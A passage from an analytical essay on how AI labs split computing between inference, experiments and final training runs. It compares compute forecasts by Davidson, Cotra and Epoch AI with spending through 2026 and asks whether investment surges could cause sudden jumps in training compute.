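| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9bn | about $7.3bn | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |

OpenAI's inference spending roughly quadrupled in a year, while its research budget grew 1.8x. The $16.3 billion total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. These figures exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

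In 2026, demand from users became strong enough to shift chips from xAI, the company with the record training run, to a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, could earn more from Anthropic than it had spent on training Grok 4. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

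Experiments used even more of OpenAI's computing in 2024 than inference did. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget. The rest paid for tests at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs made up about 7% of all OpenAI's computing costs, including inference.

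The pattern also appears at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but only MiniMax clearly fits that expectation. All these figures are shares of dollars spent. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual FLOP was probably higher.

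More labs also had to share the supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates how much the five best-equipped developers could use in December 2025, for research and inference together.

| Lab | Computing power (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
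| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A single lab with all 6.1 million H100e could have trained a far larger model than any of the five labs did. Anthropic was catching up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its computing power grew 5.7x in 2025, compared with 4.5x at OpenAI.

The number of large models rose as well. GPT-4 was the first to pass 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold, from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, and the rest came from companies including France's Mistral, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed the threshold.

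But these models explain little of the missing growth. The 25 with compute estimates add up to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 3 alone accounts for more than a third of that. Training all 25 would have taken the world's late-2025 chips about two days. Competition between labs mattered mainly because each lab needed its own experiments and chips for users, and less because it produced many large final runs.

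More than half of the world's AI computing power was probably outside the five labs. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but about half of its machine learning capacity went to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Meta's chips were split about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and ads, according to third-party estimates that Epoch AI cites. The rest of the world's chips were used for smaller labs' language models, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics. Spending on these other uses is part of the AI boom, but it doesn't make the largest training run bigger.

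### The turn to post-training

Each version of OpenAI's GPT before GPT-5 had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. If the cluster that Epoch AI describes for GPT-4.5 ran at 40% utilization, that model's training run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which supports the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates.

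Epoch AI argues that post-training had suddenly become the better investment. Until 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining, the main run on text, as on post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, at about a hundredth of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that labs using the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. At that ratio, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

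This explains why OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which take more compute on a larger model, and it needs tasks and data that people have to design first. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

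Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the CSET forecast, told Transformer in 2025 that companies face a trade-off among pretraining, post-training and inference. His 2022 paper had pointed to physical and financial limits, but his explanation in 2025 was that labs could have trained larger models and got more value from using the same chips for other things. He suggested that xAI had tried to force a result by spending money, while its competitors invested in better algorithms.

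Other labs also held back from much larger training runs, and most leading models of the period, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Even if chip supply surged in this period, labs had less reason to use the new chips for larger runs, because a method that needed far less computing gave similar gains.

The advantage could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. After that, tripling post-training takes nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that growth might return to its earlier trend.

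### What happened with GPT-6

The first prediction came true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said its training run was the company's largest so far, using more than 100,000 chips in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang said the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*).

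Growth has not returned to 5x a year, at least at OpenAI. If GPT-6 Astra used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, as the New York Times figure implies, it used about 4.3 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 did 18 months earlier, which is growth of 2.6x a year. On the 5x trend, it would have used about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The hardware is consistent with the newspaper's figure. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 100,000 Blackwell chips (about 250,000 H100e) would reach 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 104 days, only slightly longer than the 90 to 100 days OpenAI needed for GPT-4. Longer runs contributed 1.4x a year to compute growth in the wider trend, but that contribution seems to have been missing for this run.

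The largest training runs also did not use a rising share of chips. Colossus 1's 200,000 H100e in February 2025 were about 3% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. GPT-6 Astra's 250,000 H100e were a little over 1% of what they had sold by the end of 2025. The largest run's share of OpenAI's computing power fell from between a fifth and half in 2024 to about 14% of what the company had at the end of 2025, and the company was still adding capacity in 2026.

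These numbers suggest that chip supply no longer limited OpenAI's largest training run by 2026. In 2024, OpenAI would have struggled to train GPT-4.5 with half as many chips. By 2026, it could have doubled its largest run without buying more chips, but it used the ones it had for other things. A bigger run may still follow, because PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online.

### Is the final run still the right measure?

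Most of what OpenAI did in 2025 happened outside the final training run. Its largest new model that year used less training compute than the one before, while its research budget rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

Even so, OpenAI's research compute shows no obvious speed-up. A budget 1.8 times as large, spent on chips that provide 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, buys about 2.7 times as much compute. Splitting OpenAI's year-end capacity between research and inference gives a similar figure of about 3x. Both are well below the 5x trend of the largest runs.

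Research compute could still have broken from trend after ChatGPT, because nobody has published figures for the years before it. If OpenAI's experiments grew only 2x a year until 2022, growth of 3x in 2025 would be an acceleration. Such slow growth seems unlikely for a company whose largest run grew about 4.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but experiments and final runs don't have to grow at the same rate. The combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.9x in 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimates, faster than at OpenAI alone, although that figure includes inference and covers a single year.

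It is also getting harder to decide which compute counts as part of a final run. A lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training. The compute those models used might not appear in any estimate of the run.

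The final run is still worth measuring when asking about sudden jumps, but alongside the developer's total computing capacity. Suppose OpenAI had used half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a single 100-day run. At 40% utilization, the run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The chips were in several data centers, so such a run would have been difficult and less efficient. It would also have taken chips away from users or from nearly all of the company's experiments, but it would not have required new spending on chips.

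## What does the episode show about spending that reacts to results?

ChatGPT helped set off a large rise in spending, but the computing power this spending paid for arrived over several years. Because new capacity takes time to build, more spending alone is unlikely to produce a sudden jump in the size of the largest training run. Moving existing chips into one run would be much faster, but no lab is known to have tried this on a large scale since 2022.

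### Forecasts of how investment would respond

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the US funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the most detailed forecast of such a surge. It models a "wake-up", after which investment in AI grows faster because governments and technology companies have realized what AI could be worth. In the simulations, the wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020. Davidson values 1% of those tasks at about $0.5 trillion a year, so the threshold is around $3 trillion a year.

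Davidson split the money behind the largest run into two parts:

> Spending on the largest run = world spending on computing × the largest run's share

After the wake-up, he expected world spending to grow about 1.25x a year. His full *Takeoff speeds report* bases this on the growth of TSMC's revenue, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War and the time needed to build a chip factory. He called the evidence weak, but said growth above 1.49x a year would surprise him. He expected the largest run's share to grow 2.1x a year until it reached a ceiling. Multiplying the two gives 2.6x a year at first, then 1.25x once the share stops rising. (Davidson reports continuous growth rates of 22%, 75% and 97%, converted here to yearly factors. Elsewhere he guesses 3x a year for the share.)

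The wake-up changes growth less than its name suggests. Davidson already expected the cost of the most expensive run to grow 2.1x a year, from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. The wake-up raises that rate to 2.6x, a speed-up of 1.25x that would take years to show up in estimates of training compute.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated in 2020 how much a company would pay for one training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarizes her reasoning. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025. For 2040, she started from the cash and borrowing power of the largest technology companies and assumed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final run. That left about $100 billion for the run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in that time, spending would have to double every 2 to 2.5 years.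 She capped it at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If so, companies have a reason to invest heavily before AI transforms the economy, and a latecomer will have less easy progress left to make all at once. He gave no figure for investment. His test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

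Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt transition, disagreed in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse AI might come first, but thought it might not produce the exciting result that led to a "boardroom decision to go all in and invest $100M". On his view, investment can rise suddenly even if the technology improves steadily, because executives react to particular results.

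### How the forecasts compare with what happened

The table also includes a forecast from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, made their final forecasts by 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: world spending on AI computing | 1.25x a year | 1.76x (chips, early 2024 to late 2025) |
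| Davidson: largest run's share | 2.1x a year | about 2.0x |
| Davidson: spending on the largest run | 2.6x a year | about 3.5x since 2020 |
| Cotra: most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | about $500 million (Grok 4) |
| Superforecasters: most expensive run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | already higher in 2023 |

Davidson's share depends on the length of a run as well as the number of chips. The 2.0x comes from dividing 5x yearly growth in training compute by 2.5x growth in the world's supply, so it leaves out the unusual growth in supply in 2023.

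Davidson was right that a wake-up would bring faster growth rather than a sudden jump. But in his model, the early growth comes mostly from the largest run using a rising share of the world's chips, because concentrating chips is quicker than expanding chip factories. Instead, world spending rose faster than he thought plausible, while the largest run showed no clear acceleration. Its 3.5x growth is the trend since 2020, so it is not evidence of a wake-up. By 2026 the largest known run was using a smaller share of the world's chips than the record run of early 2025.

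Production could expand so quickly because AI used only a small part of the chip industry. Davidson had noted this problem with his comparisons, since the AI chip market could grow by displacing other chips. His 1.25x figure may be a better guide once AI takes most of the world's advanced chip production and further growth requires new factories.

The wave also began well before AI could plausibly automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations might be enough to start such a wave earlier. ChatGPT fits that description, but the companies responded too gradually for a single threshold to describe their behavior well. They redirected budgets in 2023, raised them in 2024 and did not exceed their earlier spending path until 2025.

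Cotra's forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of two, which is good for a five-year forecast of something growing this fast. In August 2022, after technology stocks had fallen, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely. Her ratio of project cost to run cost helps explain the shortfall, because companies were willing to spend the money but put less of it into one run. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its research computing budget in 2024, so its total research computing cost about ten times as much as the final runs, which is the top of her range for that ratio.

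Secrecy explains the superforecasters' error better than ChatGPT's release does. Some of them argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, but costs had already risen. By then OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 without announcing it, and that was probably the run that made their forecast too low by 2023.

### Does each step take longer than the last?

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would soon slow because investors proceed in steps. A company builds some capacity, sells what it produces, judges the returns and then decides whether to build more. Expanding a thousandfold at once would be ruinous if the returns disappointed, whereas expanding tenfold three times gives investors two chances to stop. As an example of investors' caution, Epoch AI cites Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which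 investors and chip manufacturers met with disbelief. Building in steps also lets researchers check how well a method works at one size before paying for the next.

Each step also takes longer than the one before. These are Epoch AI's estimates of the time from planning to use, by how much a lab is investing in computing:

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
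| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes from this that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, though elsewhere in the essay it treats eight months as its main estimate and four as plausible. The estimates for large projects rest on few cases, and the most expensive step has no precedent in AI.

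Suppose investors expand computing capacity tenfold, wait for it to be built, and then watch the results for six months before deciding whether to expand again. If construction takes two years, each tenfold step takes 2.5 years, and capacity grows 2.5x a year on average. If construction takes three years, growth falls to 1.9x a year, and if it takes four, to 1.7x. Growth therefore slows as construction times lengthen, even if investors are just as enthusiastic at every step.

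Epoch AI applied the argument to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to about 2035, which implies average growth of roughly 1.55x a year.

Spending in 2026 doesn't show the slowdown. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled, and hyperscaler capex grew 87%, faster than in 2025. Part of OpenAI's increase may reflect chip rental prices, which rose about 30% in early 2026. If the company paid that increase on everything it used, which is unlikely under long contracts, its spending in constant prices grew about 2.3x, almost the same rate as before. One year is also a short test, because many of the projects companies paid for in 2026 began earlier.

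Companies started new projects before earlier ones had paid off. The four largest spenders planned to spend more in 2027 even as their free cash flow fell sharply. Overlapping projects weaken the step-by-step argument, because companies can make decisions less than two years apart even when each project has a two-year lead time. The companies still revised their plans often and raised their guidance for 2026 several times during the year, so they seem to have been judging demand from sales and customer orders instead of waiting for finished sites.

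The claim that bigger projects take longer has better support. xAI took four months to get 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1, and those chips would have cost about $2.8 billion at 2024 prices. Colossus 2 reached 1.5 million H100e about 21 months after Epoch AI's records for the site begin. At under $15,000 per H100e, its chips would have cost roughly $22 billion. An eightfold increase in chip cost therefore added about 17 months, or somewhat more than a year for each tenfold increase, even at a company known for building fast. This comparison slightly overstates how long large projects take, because Colossus 2 opened in stages and had 280,000 H100e within eight months.

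Epoch AI's best example of a long lead time, Meta's Hyperion site, is now less convincing, because Epoch AI expects the site roughly two years sooner than it did in 2025. Epoch AI had acknowledged that lead times might shorten if companies got permits before they had funding, or if a government pushed hard enough.

The lead-time argument applies to a lab's total computing. Epoch AI thought the largest training runs might keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if labs gave them a larger share of that total. At OpenAI, the largest run's share fell instead.

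### How delivery time turns a surge into growth

Suppose companies suddenly want k times as much computing as they had planned, but suppliers need T years to deliver it. If deliveries rise at a steady percentage rate, then during those years:

> Yearly growth = earlier growth × k^(1/T)

The next table applies this to a fivefold surge. Its last column assumes that all the extra computing goes to the largest training run, whose compute was already growing 5x a year, or 2.2x in six months, without a surge.

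| Delivery time | Yearly growth multiplied by | Growth of the largest run in the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25x | 11.2x |
| 1 year | 5x | 5.0x |
| 2 years | 2.24x | 3.3x |
| 3 years | 1.71x | 2.9x |
| 5 years | 1.38x | 2.6x |

In the top row, the surge ends after six months, so computing rises fivefold above its path and never reaches 25-fold. A fivefold rise would be an obvious jump. With three-year delivery, the largest run grows 2.9x in six months instead of 2.2x, a difference far smaller than the usual error in estimates of training compute.

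Actual capex rose fivefold from 2023 to 2026, or 1.72x a year, which almost exactly matches the three-year row. But capex would have roughly doubled on its earlier path, so the surge left it about 2.4 times higher than it would otherwise have been. Over three years, that gives the excess of 1.34x a year.

If bigger projects take longer, a larger surge would be less dramatic than its size suggests. For example, the first expansion might take two years, and each further tenfold increase might add a year.

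| Surge | Delivery time | Yearly growth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 2.2x |
| 100-fold | 4 years | 3.2x |
| 1,000-fold | 5 years | 4.0x |

Under this rule the extra growth always stays below 10x a year, however much money companies have. The limit is sensitive to the rule, rising to about 32x a year if each tenfold increase adds only eight months.

Steady delivery is a reasonable assumption for a whole industry, where many projects finish at different times, but a poor one for a single lab. In its first six weeks, Amazon's New Carlisle site gained more computing power than Anthropic, its intended user, had in total at the end of 2024. The opening barely changed the trend for the world's largest site, but it could have caused a sudden jump in computing power for a lab waiting for those chips.

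### What would make delivery much faster

The delivery time falls from years to weeks when the chips already exist. In 100 days, half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed a training run more than three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, and all of them could have completed one nearly seven times the size.

Pooling several labs' chips would allow a far larger run. The five best-equipped labs together had 6.1 million H100e, enough for about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 23 times GPT-6 Astra's figure. Nobody has shown that such a run would work well across so many sites with different kinds of chips, so the practical limit is lower.

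Davidson considered this the most likely way for training compute to rise suddenly. He guessed that a single run could realistically use at most 10% of the computing the world's chips can do in a year, for instance 30% of the chips for four months. For the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, at 40% utilization, that limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times Grok 4's training compute. He thought engineering problems would normally keep the share used by a single run from growing more than about tenfold every two years, but could imagine it growing a hundredfold in one year if people tried hard enough. In his most extreme example, one buyer takes most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a model 100 times larger than any before it.

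Companies can also rent chips from one another, as Anthropic did with all of Colossus 1. A similar deal could pool chips for a larger training run, but most rentals would be harder to arrange because cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers.

A lab can also shorten the wait for new capacity, as xAI did by moving into an existing factory. Spare chips, empty buildings with power and unused production lines all shorten it too. Less spare capacity might be available in a future surge than TSMC had in 2023, since the makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out by 2025.

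In 2021, a lab could have bought the computing for Yudkowsky's $100 million boardroom decision in about six months, according to Epoch AI's table. Training runs then cost tens of millions of dollars at most, so the result could have been several times larger than any earlier run. By 2025, Grok 4 had cost about $500 million, so a tenfold increase would cost $5 billion and probably require a new data center. Boards can still make sudden decisions, but the construction that follows takes longer now that runs are larger.

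### Did budgets follow capability, revenue or rivals?

ChatGPT was a clear success, so it can't show how companies react to mixed or bad news. Two events in early 2025 are better evidence of that.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best and had apparently been cheap to train. Investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. The companies buying the chips did not cut their plans. Meta had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 just before the crash, and Alphabet announced about $75 billion soon after it. Meta ended up spending $72.2 billion and Alphabet $91.5 billion.

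Share prices and budgets therefore responded very differently to the same news. Managers may have reasoned that cheaper AI would attract more users, or that a strong Chinese competitor made it riskier to fall behind. Either belief would lead them to keep spending, so we can't infer from the episode which one they held. The episode shows that a result suggesting AI needs less computing doesn't automatically reduce investment.

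OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, disappointed in a different way. It was larger and more expensive than its predecessors, but many users found the improvement modest, and smaller reasoning models did better at mathematics and programming. The result changed how OpenAI used its chips, as the company turned to post-training for GPT-5, but it had no visible effect on how many chips the company wanted. OpenAI's total spending on computing still more than doubled in 2025.

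Revenue explains the labs' own spending fairly well. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that August, and the computing power it could use grew 5.7x over the year. In 2026 it paid a premium for about $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter, most likely because customers wanted more than it could otherwise serve. But computing power also affects revenue, because a lab that is short of chips can't sell as much.

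Revenue is a weaker explanation for the hyperscalers' capex, which grew much faster than their sales. Some of that capex was a response to expected revenue, because labs had signed long contracts and Microsoft reported more demand than it could supply. The timing also roughly fits Mark Liu's prediction that capex would rise once generative AI earned money.

Meta is the best counterexample. It had no large cloud business renting computers to AI labs, yet it raised capex by 84% in 2025, more than Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft. Advertising revenue from better recommendation systems, which used about half of Meta's chips, could explain part of the increase. Competition probably explains much of the rest. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was far riskier than investing too much. A company that believes this will match its rivals' spending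 even when its own returns are uncertain.

Spending probably reacted most to new AI capabilities and competitors' moves in 2023, when there was little AI revenue to react to, and revenue became more important in 2025 and 2026. Spending can rise more suddenly when it reacts to capabilities or competitors, because a striking result or a rival's announcement can change every company's plans in the same week, while revenue builds up over months and lets suppliers see demand coming.

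### Would a stronger trigger have a different effect?

One reading of the episode is that investment surges are too slow to cause sudden jumps in training compute. ChatGPT was about as strong a commercial signal as a new technology could give, the companies that reacted were among the richest in the world, and TSMC had spare factory lines. Even so, spending took more than two years to rise above its earlier trend, and the largest training runs stayed near theirs. The next surge would start from far higher spending, so companies would need larger sites and perhaps new chip factories.

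The other reading is that one case with scarce chips can't rule out a jump under different conditions. In 2023 labs had few spare chips to move and many uses for the ones they had. ChatGPT also gave them a reason to serve more users, which competes with training for chips. If a result showed that one much larger training run would produce something of enormous value, such as an AI that could do most research by itself, labs would have a reason to shift chips from serving users to training.

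A government might also react differently from a company. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* considers a national project funded at the Apollo program's peak share of US GDP, about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that level would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is roughly two years ahead of the existing trend, or about 25 times more compute if the trend is 5x a year.

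The hyperscalers' capex of $777 billion in 2026 exceeds the imagined project's $732 billion over three years. If AI chips take about half of that capex, as in 2025, spending on chips alone exceeds the project's average of $244 billion a year. Yet the project's training run, at 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, would use over 100 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute. Some of the gap exists because the private money was spent more recently and much of the hardware isn't running yet. Most of the rest exists because the private chips are divided among many companies and uses, while the project would put nearly everything into one run.

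The evidence is therefore quite strong against a sudden jump in training compute from new spending alone, but weak against one from concentrating existing chips on a single run. Concentration has become more important since 2024, because the world's stock of chips has grown faster than the largest known run. A lab would need an extraordinary reason to give up its customers and experiments for several months, but if it had one, it could start without waiting for new data centers to be built.

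### What forecasters now assume

Many forecasters now expect growth in computing power to slow later this decade. Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to level off after 2027, and Epoch AI's lead-time estimate puts average growth in OpenAI's computing power at well under 2x a year until 2035. Forecasters differ more on when growth will slow than on whether it will, and spending in 2026 exceeded several earlier expectations.

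*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect AI's abilities. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long those tasks take humans. The research group METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

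In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve when labs run experiments, and experiments also need computing. Slower growth in computing therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer new ideas. Since both computing and the horizon had grown at steady rates, the authors derive a simple rule:

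> Future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the continuous rate, so halving it doubles the doubling time. OpenAI's research computing and the time horizon both grew about 3.3x a year. If computing growth halved, to 1.8x a year, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because AI would reach that level later, so more of the progress would have to happen during the slow period.

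The paper tested one part of its model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose larger and smaller versions use nearly the same algorithms. A single relationship between training compute and time horizon, fitted to 30 data points, explained about 91% of the variation within each group. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, though part of the flattening disappeared after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The paper describes this evidence as limited because it covers only two model families.

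They also estimated OpenAI's research computing from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, and found nearly steady exponential growth. That suggests ChatGPT did not cause a large break in the company's research computing either. But the series has few points, and converting dollars to FLOP meant guessing which chips OpenAI used and what it paid.

The forecast's most doubtful assumption is that computing limits experiments so tightly that extra research labor, human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops working if AI starts improving algorithms quickly without more chips. AI could then keep advancing at its old pace, or faster, even after spending growth slowed.
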